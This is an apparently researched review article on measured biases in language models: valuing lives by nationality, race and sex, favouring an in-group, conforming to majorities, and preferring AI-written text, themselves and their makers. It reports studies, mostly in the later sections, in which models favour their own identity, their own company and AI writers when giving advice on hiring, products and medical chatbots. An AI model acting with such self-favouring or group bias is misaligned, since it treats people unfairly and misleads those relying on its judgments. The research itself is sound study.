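| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 148 |

The model prefers country A by the same amount in every row, but in the lower rows its choices depend less on how many people survive. When the slope is 0.2, saving ten times as many people adds less utility than switching from country B to country A. A ratio of 12 could therefore come from a modest preference combined with a weak response to the number of people saved.

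A flat slope also magnifies errors in the gap. With a slope of 0.2 and an estimated gap of 0.5, the ratio is 7 if the true gap is 0.4 and 20 if it is 0.6. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable than the distances between them. When two curves have different slopes, the ratio also changes with the number of lives, so no single exchange rate describes them exactly.

A large ratio can still be harmful. A model that actually chose one Japanese patient over nine American ones would be a terrible guide to rationing medicine, whether it favoured Japanese patients or ignored the number of patients on each side.

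### Newer models, race and sex

In October 2025, Arctotherium ran the experiment on newer models and compared lives by race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models valued White lives far below all others. GPT-5 valued lives of the other races almost equally, but valued a White life only a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a White life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one.

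The gaps between men and women were smaller. All the models valued women above men. One woman was worth about 1.5 men to Claude Haiku 4.5 and more than four men to GPT-5 Mini.

Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception and valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. Because this result matches Musk's views, Arctotherium suspected that xAI had produced it deliberately and urged the company to publish its method. But the match is weak evidence of intent, since general training against stereotypes could also produce an equal result.

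The results for immigration suggest that models respond to the wording as much as to the people it describes. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, above only officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It valued one undocumented immigrant at roughly 7,000 ICE officers. The two labels for immigrants refer to largely the same people, so they should have had similar values if the exchange rate measured how much the model values a person's life. The model had probably learned that sympathetic writers use "undocumented immigrants" and hostile writers use "illegal aliens".

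### What the question leaves unsaid

A critic who writes as nostalgebraist reran the study's code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and argued that the models might not be answering the question the researchers intended. A model might be asked to choose between 600 Christians surviving an illness and 500 Muslims surviving it, without being told what happens to the other group in either case. It could therefore read the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, without treating its answer as a decision about who dies.

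To test this, nostalgebraist reworded each option to state both who would survive and who would die. The differences by religion and nationality became much smaller for both models but did not disappear. On the study's own interpretation, the new wording should have meant the same as the old.

News that someone survived can also carry information about the rest of the world. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so a report that a Nigerian has recovered from it is simply good news. A report that an American has recovered also implies that someone in America caught malaria, which could point to an outbreak. Someone who cared equally about both patients could still prefer the first report.

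Mantas Mazeika, the study's lead author, replied that this problem does not arise with "terminal illness", which exists everywhere. His team had also tried specifying that the patients would otherwise die, to rule out differences in health care as an explanation, and the gaps had barely changed. His reply answers the malaria example well.

His reply about the reworded prompt is less convincing. He accepted that the study should have been clearer about whether one option excluded the other, and said that different wordings describe different states of the world, whose utilities could reasonably differ. But he argued that the original question already made fairly clear that only one group would survive. If the models were already answering on that basis, stating it outright should have changed their answers little.

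### Room for no preference

A forced choice cannot show directly that a model considers two lives equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o every pairing of the same 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no middle, the model had to favour one country in each pair, and it again preferred some countries to others. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair, which gave all 11 countries the same score.

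Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their result isn't a corrected version of the ten-to-one figure. It does show that the ranking depends on ruling out the answer most people would consider right. Models often take a neutral answer when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

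A model might also answer neutrally because post-training has taught it not to state a preference it still has. Similarly, GPT-3.5 rejected sexist sentences that it had completed itself.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method can detect indifference anyway, because models tend to choose the same letter when they have no preference. GPT-4o chose option A when offered $3,000 or a car, and chose A again when the researchers swapped the two. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in either position, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, and the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices better with this averaging.

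This largely answers the complaint that the order of the options produced the results, because a habit of choosing A can't favour Japan if Japan is option B half the time. It also suggests that GPT-4o was not indifferent between countries, since an indifferent model would have split its choices evenly. The most natural explanation is that the model has a real but weak tendency to favour some countries, which decides the answer when nothing else can. The hiring models in the study by Castleman and colleagues behaved similarly, choosing by race or sex mainly when candidates were equally qualified.

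Reasoning seems to weaken this tendency. In his exchange with nostalgebraist, Mazeika said that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could write out their reasoning before choosing, although he gave no figures. He likened the difference between forced-choice answers, which allow only a letter, and reasoned ones to that between snap and considered judgements.

### The same question in a different task

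Two studies from June 2026 repeated parts of the experiment. (The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* also puts forced choices to newer models, but it compares countries on influence and trust, not on lives.)

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across different tasks. They gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Sometimes they asked the question on its own, and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

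The broad order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). But the list ranged from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, which almost any sensible model would rank far apart. The order within the human-life category was the least stable of the six. When the researchers compared the two contexts where each model's rankings of human lives differed most, the correlation averaged 0.71. Some models were much more consistent about lives than others, with a correlation of 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B.

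Exchange rates also changed with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for one pair in ten it was about 22 times. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing one utility by another, without fitting curves to different numbers of lives, so their figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's ratio of ten. They still cast doubt on the idea that a model has one fixed rate.

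A model can also favour different countries depending on the question. Trhlik and colleagues describe an audit by Kerche and co-authors in which GPT-4o-mini favoured rich Western countries across a wide range of comparisons, some entirely subjective. GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers. But when asked whose lives to save, GPT-4o ranked the United States and four European countries lowest. Training text that praises rich countries and also expresses concern for people in poor ones could explain both results, while a general preference for Nigerians over Americans would not.

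### Do the choices predict decisions?

The other study from June 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman first measured seven models' preferences over countries, religions, animal species and policies. As in the original study, the models' choices were consistent. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94% of the others.

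The researchers then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese into English. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving lives in a certain country. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Judges that did not know which was which preferred the work for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

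The quality of the models' work changed with what they were told, but not with their own rankings of countries or religions. When the researchers urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the model's work only 40.5% of the time over work it had done with no sponsor.

This is reassuring if the worry is that a model might secretly put less effort into work that benefits a group it ranks low. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the model's task is to choose between groups. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of their work.

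Studies of medical decisions show how much the available answers matter, although the two described here did not compare patients by nationality or race. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models mostly agreed with the human majority about who should receive a transplant, for example by favouring younger patients, but they gave the minority answer much less often than people did. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of whether patients' own behaviour should affect their treatment, models opted for a random choice between patients in 82.6% of trials, and reasoning models did so more often than others. By contrast, 67.6% of people chose one particular patient. A lottery is a reasonable way to decide between equal claims, but the forced-choice format excludes it.

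Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black people both in valuing lives and in hiring, but its preference was much smaller in hiring. In Arctotherium's experiment, it treated one Black life as equal to more than 12 White ones. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it favoured applicants with Black names by only 0.70 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since jobs and lives are different goods.

The exchange rates are best read as a measure of which description a model tends to pick when it must choose quickly and with little other information. They are a reasonable warning about the direction of a bias but a poor estimate of its size. They are most likely to matter in tasks that resemble the experiment, such as when a donor asks a chatbot to name one country to help and wants only the name.

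## Do language models side with a group they are placed in?

When researchers make a language model a member of a group, it often favours the other members, even if the group is only a name. The models that ranked lives by country, by contrast, did not belong to any of the countries. Three recent models treat both groups equally at first. Most of the favouritism in other models seems to come from copying either human writing or the behaviour of the model's own group.

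In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When the participants then divided rewards between other people, they tended to give more to members of their own group, although they gained nothing by it and the groups had no shared history. Psychologists call these minimal groups, and they call a person's own group the in-group and other groups out-groups. Tajfel and John Turner later developed social identity theory, which holds that people base part of their identity on their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. A language model has no obvious self-esteem to protect, so if it favours an arbitrary group, the cause is probably something else.

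### Sentences about "us" and "them"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests, in which 77 models completed sentence openings such as "We are" and "They are" without being assigned to a group. Nearly all the base models, and some models with post-training, wrote more positively about "us" and more negatively about "them".

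An earlier version of the study, by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), covers 56 models. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences, and a separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 45% of its "We are" sentences were positive.

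People write in much the same way. In four collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, sentences about "us" had 68% higher odds of being positive, and sentences about "them" had 69% higher odds of being negative. On each measure, at least 42 of the 56 models were statistically indistinguishable from this human average. Chatbot users also show the pattern, according to Tech Policy Press' *new research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*.

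The researchers then trained several small, older models on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "us" than for "them", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "them". Afterwards, the odds were 361% and 550% higher, respectively. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republican posts produced the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

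Filtering the posts could prevent this. When the researchers removed every positive sentence about "us" and every negative sentence about "them", GPT-2 ended up with about as little bias as it had started with, or less. Removing only half of either kind made little difference.

These experiments are good evidence that models learn the pattern from text, but little evidence about whether a model takes sides. "We are" often begins a company's description of itself, while "they are" often begins a complaint. One model in the study continued "We are" by describing a group of talented young people. It could have learned that from many websites, and nobody had told it that it belonged to such a group.

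### Groups with meaningless names

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran simulations with 20 agents, all copies of the same model, and assigned half to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the simulation randomly paired the agent whose turn it was with another agent. The first agent then chose an action, such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising its partner, or staying neutral.

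Lee ran the simulation with six small models whose weights are public. All six favoured their own group when the prompt showed which group the partner belonged to, and none did when the prompt hid it. Compliments made up a larger share of Llama 3.1 8B's actions towards its own group than towards outsiders, by 11.9 percentage points. Qwen3-8B had the strongest preference, and its share of neutral actions was 30.1 points higher towards outsiders than towards its own group.

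The agents did not criticise or gossip more when they could see the groups. They disadvantaged outsiders mostly by giving them fewer compliments and cooperating with them less, so an auditor who counted only hostile actions would have missed the bias. Their stated reasons were more revealing, because the agents mentioned the group names in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 1% or less when the names were hidden.

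Competition for resources can make human groups more hostile to each other, so in some simulations Lee limited how often an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance. Favouritism did not rise significantly in any of the models under these limits, and in Qwen3-8B it fell.

Some models may recognise this kind of experiment, since Tajfel's work appears in many textbooks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on the classic experiment and a counterfactual version. The model favoured its own group in both, but more strongly in the classic version, where it scored 0.22 to 0.25 on the study's favouritism index, than in the counterfactual one, where it scored 0.13 to 0.15. It also often refused to take part. In one version, it refused 23.8% of the time without an assigned personality and about 2% of the time with one. If recognition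 explains the difference in favouritism, part of the effect of a group name comes from a model reproducing a well-known result.

### When giving has a cost

A model could favour its group because of the group's name or because of its members' behaviour, and a long simulation mixes the two causes. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated them in about 4,400 small societies, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

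Each of the main societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. Across these decisions, Chen varied whether the agent saw the log and whether it saw the group names.

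In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the other it could keep as many as it liked. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider, so an even split scores 0 and giving everything to the insider scores 10.

| Model | Effect of group names, free giving | Effect of group names, costly giving | Further effect of history, costly giving |
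|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The names alone led GPT-5.6 Terra to give nearly everything to its own group when it could not keep points for itself, but their effect fell to 2.3 points when it could. Across the 12 OpenAI models that had reacted strongly to names, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. The ten rounds of history then became the main source of favouritism in most models. With both names and history, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all ten points to the insider, even though it could have kept them.

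Chen concludes that a bare group name has a large effect mostly because the giver loses nothing by giving. Givers also had nothing to lose in every earlier minimal-group experiment on models that Chen could find, including a second 2026 study by Lee in which models divided points once. The same was true of Tajfel's experiments on people, who could not award money to themselves. The prompt's wording also contributed. When Chen deleted the sentence "you receive nothing either way", GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one side in 25% of cases, down from more than half.

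Part of the drop, however, arises because a model that keeps more points has fewer to divide unequally. An agent that keeps seven points and gives the other three to the insider scores only 3, although the outsider gets nothing. The models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average without a history, while nearly all of them kept fewer than three with one. The scores therefore probably understate how much the names matter when models can keep points for themselves, and overstate how much history adds.

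The size of the history effect also depends on the prompt. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini. In nine of the stronger models, it remained under every rewording, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine.

### Copying what the group does

The arithmetic cannot explain the results Chen got after replacing the real logs with invented ones. In one invented history, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split their points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

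GPT-5.6 Terra scored 9.0 after the first history, 0.2 after the second and −9.0 after the third, meaning that it gave nearly everything to outsiders once it had seen its own group do so. All 18 models favoured the outsider after the third history, although the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, did so by less than a point. For most models, the scores after the first and third histories were about equally far from zero, whereas a fixed preference for their own side should have weakened the reversal.

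The invented histories also explain why GPT-6 Astra had seemed impartial. In the live societies it split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, so every agent saw only even splits and had no favouritism to copy. When Chen gave it a log in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. It favoured its group by 5.0 points when the log contained only other agents' favouritism, and by 0.2 when the log contained only its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. A company might therefore find no favouritism when it tests either model alone, but see it appear when the model works alongside agents that favour their own groups.

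Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group more strongly when the group favoured outsiders. It favoured outsiders by 3.2 points after seeing its group do so, but favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after seeing the group favour its own members. Its training may have made it less likely to favour its own side, though Chen's experiments can't show the cause.

A good personal record could outweigh group membership. In another history, each group favoured itself, but one insider had been stingy with the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider. The four smallest gave more to the stingy insider, perhaps because they were worse at keeping track of individuals.

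Agents extended the group's habits to newcomers they knew only by a group name. But when Chen hid the group names and gave familiar agents new aliases, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer connect anyone with the log.

### Following the group into a wrong answer

Group membership can also affect which answers a model accepts as correct. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that people conformed much more often when the actors seemed to belong to their own group.

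Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted the experiment for 12 models with public weights. The questions covered line lengths, science and logic, and the researchers tested each model only on questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. They then asked each question again after showing the model answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often people and models switched to the wrong answer.

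| Who gave the wrong answer | People (1990) | Models, answer only | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups mentioned | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The in-group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| An out-group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The models moved in the same directions as people, but by less. An in-group majority raised the models' rate by about a quarter, compared with about four fifths for people. Distrust of outsiders was the stronger effect in the models, since an out-group majority cut their rate by more than two fifths.

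When the models reasoned before answering, they followed the majority half as often, and group membership made no significant difference on average. Reasoning may not help much in practice, because companies often limit it to save money. The models tested were fairly small or old, with at most 72 billion parameters, and none was a recent flagship.

The figures for models are averages across three kinds of group. In one version, models were told only that they belonged to Group Blue and that others belonged to Group Green. This version produced the strongest distrust, with models following an out-group majority only 4.2% of the time. In a second version, one group was the model's own family, such as Llama or Gemma, and the other was GPT models.

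In the third version, the model was an AI assistant among other AI assistants and humans. It followed an AI majority 17.4% of the time and a human majority 11.8% of the time. The rate for human majorities was not significantly different from the 13.3% when there were no groups, so the models gave extra weight to AI systems without clearly discounting people. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to take human input seriously, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human. The models may also expect AI systems to be better at exam questions, in which case they would have treated the label partly as a sign of accuracy.

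Other results support the idea that models use labels as clues about reliability. When the prompt described the seven participants as "safety-aligned" and gave the model itself no such status, the model followed their wrong answer 19.6% of the time. When the prompt described them as not safety-aligned, the rate was 6.2%. Being safety-aligned has little to do with judging the length of a line, but unlike "Group Blue", it sounds like a reason for trust.

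The models responded differently from people when one other participant gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, such an ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a correct answer from an out-group participant raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4% when the majority belonged to the in-group. A correct answer from an in-group participant made almost no difference. In a team of AI agents, a correction from an outsider could therefore make a mistake more likely to persist, although this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

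### When the outsider is right

Distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate in these tests because the majority was always wrong, but it does harm when the outsider is right. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and showed them answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a less similar persona.

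GPT-4o answered a set of difficult exam questions alongside two peers, one almost identical to its persona and the other completely unrelated. It was right 87% of the time when the similar peer gave the correct answer and the unrelated peer gave a wrong one, but only 58% of the time when the peers swapped answers. When the similar peer was only slightly closer to the persona than the other peer, the figures were 73% and 72%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

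The 29-point gap is much larger than anything Soffer and colleagues found, but it may reflect the expertise that personas imply rather than loyalty to similar peers. In one example from the study, the similar peer is a data scientist and the distant one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. A sensible person might well trust the data scientist on a technical question, whatever their own job. The prompts also required the models to adopt a persona and answer without reasoning, which encourages them to guess quickly whom that character would believe.

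Favouritism nearly disappeared when Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas, so the descriptions caused it. It was also stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate on its own. This fits both explanations, because any clue about an answer's source is more useful when the model is less likely to get the answer right by itself.

### Loyalty or imitation?

If a model is loyal to its group, it should keep some preference for the group when the other members stop favouring it, and should not abandon the group as soon as someone assigns the model to another. A model that is imitating should follow whatever behaviour it has seen. Chen's invented histories support imitation, since the models' favouritism vanished or reversed when the group's favouritism did.

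Agents also tended to side with their new group when they changed groups. Chen offered agents in societies of three unequally wealthy groups a free move, and agents from eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted. The agents mostly explained that their group had treated them well, so their refusals may not show loyalty to the group itself. Chen then showed each agent invented futures in which it had joined another group. Agents from 14 of the 15 models then favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shift was 9.8 points, although the model usually still said that it preferred its old group.

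The models' response to betrayal is less decisive evidence. When two members of an agent's own group mistreated it and the others went along with them, most models stopped giving to the group and kept eight or nine of their ten points. People also turn away from groups that mistreat them, so this doesn't rule out loyalty. The models' response to attempts at repair is more informative. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored the agent's attachment better than an apology from the culprits or the return of the points. An imitator should respond this way, because a reprimand shows how the group expects its members to behave.

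Group names also affect whom a model imitates. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, models copied a wrong answer more than twice as often when it came from their own group. Someone who favours outsiders because their group does could be called loyal to the group's customs, but the models had no history with Group Blue and gained nothing from agreeing with it. Soffer and colleagues think the effect most likely comes from the training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. This would also explain why reasoning weakens the effect so easily.

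Models can also develop favouritism without imitating anyone. In experiments described in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, models formed new biases while assigning tasks to members of different groups. Their assignments were more unequal than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse. In people, this kind of bias can arise when someone has a good or bad early experience with a few members of a group and then stops trying the others. For example, a manager who belongs to neither group might give the first difficult job to someone from Group Green, see it go badly and never try Group Green again. Encouraging the models to explore reduced the inequality most reliably.

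## Do language models favour AI, themselves or their makers?

Language models usually choose text written by AI over text written by people, and they favour whichever model the prompt says they are. There is little evidence yet that this reflects loyalty to AI as a group. Models seem to prefer similar kinds of writing, and their self-preference moves to a competitor when someone gives them the competitor's name. A model's preferences for AI text, for itself and for its maker need separate tests, because it could have any one of them without the others.

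Unlike the conformity experiments by Soffer and colleagues, most studies of AI writing do not tell the model which text came from AI, so it can react only to the text.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose a product to recommend, a paper to include in a literature review or a film to buy. The test covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by a model, and the researchers showed each pair of descriptions in both orders. Human judges made some of the same choices without knowing which descriptions came from AI. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the AI description.

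| Item | AI writer | Models | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models might have chosen the AI descriptions because those descriptions were better. Laurito and colleagues used the human judges to check this, reasoning that people should also notice any real sign of quality in the writing. The check works best for products, because the human and AI advertisements described the same features. GPT-4 had reduced each human advertisement to a list of facts, and the models wrote their versions from that list. People mostly preferred the human version.

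The other results are weaker. The models wrote film summaries from only a title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style. For papers, the preprint *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) called the evidence inconclusive because AI may simply write better abstracts. The study also had only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item.

Models' tendency to pick an option because of its position may hide some of their preference for AI text. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content in 80% of comparisons, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. If each pair is shown in both orders, the model will choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall.

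Some of the preference could also be a familiar social bias. Laurito and colleagues suggest that human writing sometimes contains signs of a marginalised identity, such as class or nationality, which AI writing lacks. The Gemma models that favoured loan applicants with fluent English may have reacted to such signs.

### A shared taste

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the data can also be used to test whether each model preferred its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated any such self-preference from two other effects: how appealing the writer's text is to every model, and how much the chooser likes AI text in general. Because the data include every combination of writer and chooser, self-preference is the average for models judging their own text minus the average for models judging another model's.

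Models chose AI descriptions of products 78.8% of the time when the description was their own and 77.5% when another model had written it. The figures were 60.5% and 61.5% for papers, and 67.4% and 62.0% for films. Overall, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five choosing models with the five writing models, treating each pair as if it were one model. Seventeen of the 120 gave a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be due to chance.

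The test would very probably have detected a five-point premium but could have missed a three-point one. Its author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question affects his business. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

A preference that models share can harm people who write without AI, even if no model favours text because AI wrote it. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so a seller who wrote without AI would be at a disadvantage with any of them. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of AI writing help to a "gate tax" on taking part in the market.

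### Résumés written by the same model

Job applicants now often use a chatbot to write a résumé that another chatbot will read. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had models write a new summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person.

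GPT-4o chose its own summary over the human one about 91% of the time, after adjustment for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. The gap between the selection rates for the model's own summary and the human one was 82 percentage points for GPT-4o, 79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 72 for DeepSeek-V3. But no model had to choose between a human summary and another model's, so a general preference for AI text could explain these results.

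Comparisons between two AI summaries are a better test of self-preference, and the results were mixed. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5 points. Llama had little preference either way, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead of text features, none of the three models had a statistically clear preference for its own summaries, but those estimates were very imprecise. Llama's preference for its own text over GPT-4o's could have been anywhere from −22 to 47 points.

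Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten résumés, two for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model picked four. Across occupations, résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. The candidates' experience was identical, so an employer would mostly be rewarding people for using a chatbot.

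Telling the models to ignore who wrote the résumés and focus on content cut Llama's 79-point gap to 30 and GPT-4o's 82-point gap to 61. Xu and colleagues designed this instruction to stop models from favouring writing they recognised as their own. It could also have worked by making the models pay less attention to style, whether or not they recognised the writing as their own.

### Separating self-preference from good judgment

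Much of this research follows a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own text, and that the models better at this also favoured their own text more. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model may favour a certain style, and so both write in it and rate it highly.

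Models may also favour their own text because it is familiar. Żatuchin's review describes work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily. In another study in the review, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

Researchers can use questions with checkable answers to test whether a model has good reason to prefer its own work. Suppose models A and B disagree on 100 maths problems, and A is right on 70 and B on the other 30. When A acts as judge, it picks its own answer 75 times, only 5 more than a perfect judge would.

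The problems A got wrong are more informative. If A and an unrelated model of similar ability each pick A's wrong answer in 9 of those 30 cases, there is no sign that A favours itself. According to Żatuchin's review, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models' apparent preference for their own answers on checkable tasks was mostly justified, because those answers were right. Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, while nine favoured other models' answers.

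Researchers can also change only the label on a text. The review cites a study by Chae and colleagues in which labelling an answer as the model's own changed its score, an effect that can't come from the quality or style of the writing.

### Telling a model that it is its rival

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, varied the model's identity instead of the text. They used the word test from the Straattaal study with the names of two models, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model gave itself all the good words and the other model all the bad ones.

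On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. But GPT-4o scored only 51% and 53% through the interface that software developers use. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model lacked information about its own identity there, because the interface doesn't include the website's system prompt. So they added a line to the system prompt that gave either the model's true identity or its rival's.

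| Comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |

The models favoured whichever name they were assigned, even that of an invented model called Kingo. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning a name was not enough.

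Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not simply playing a role, because telling them to be neutral made little difference. But a model told to be neutral could still be playing the role of ChatGPT while trying to sound fair. In another test, models with no assigned identity paired good words with "me" and bad words with "not me". The researchers see this as a basic association between self and good. The pairing could also come from human writing, like the positive sentences that models wrote after "We are".

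Giving the models a false name also changed their advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of a proposed medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave an average rating of 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave averages of 4.57 and 5.12. It also rated a job candidate slightly higher if the candidate had praised whichever model it had been told it was.

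In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point, and the models' other opinions sometimes outweighed them. Even when Gemini was told its true identity, it rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer than a Gemini-powered one. But a small difference could matter to a company that asks ChatGPT which of two similar AI products to buy.

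### Companies, leaders and countries

The preference extended to the companies behind the models. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its word choices, compared with 10% when they told it that it was Gemini. The effect on company leaders was weaker. GPT-4o favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when told it was ChatGPT.

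The Decoder reports that in a demonstration by the organisation CivAI, almost all of 20 models named Gandhi as their favourite person, but the latest Grok models named Elon Musk, who founded the company that makes them. Grok 4.1 Fast cited his founding of the company as a reason. The older Grok-3 had chosen Gandhi, so the preference for Musk probably comes from changes in training or instructions rather than a general tendency of models to favour their makers' founders.

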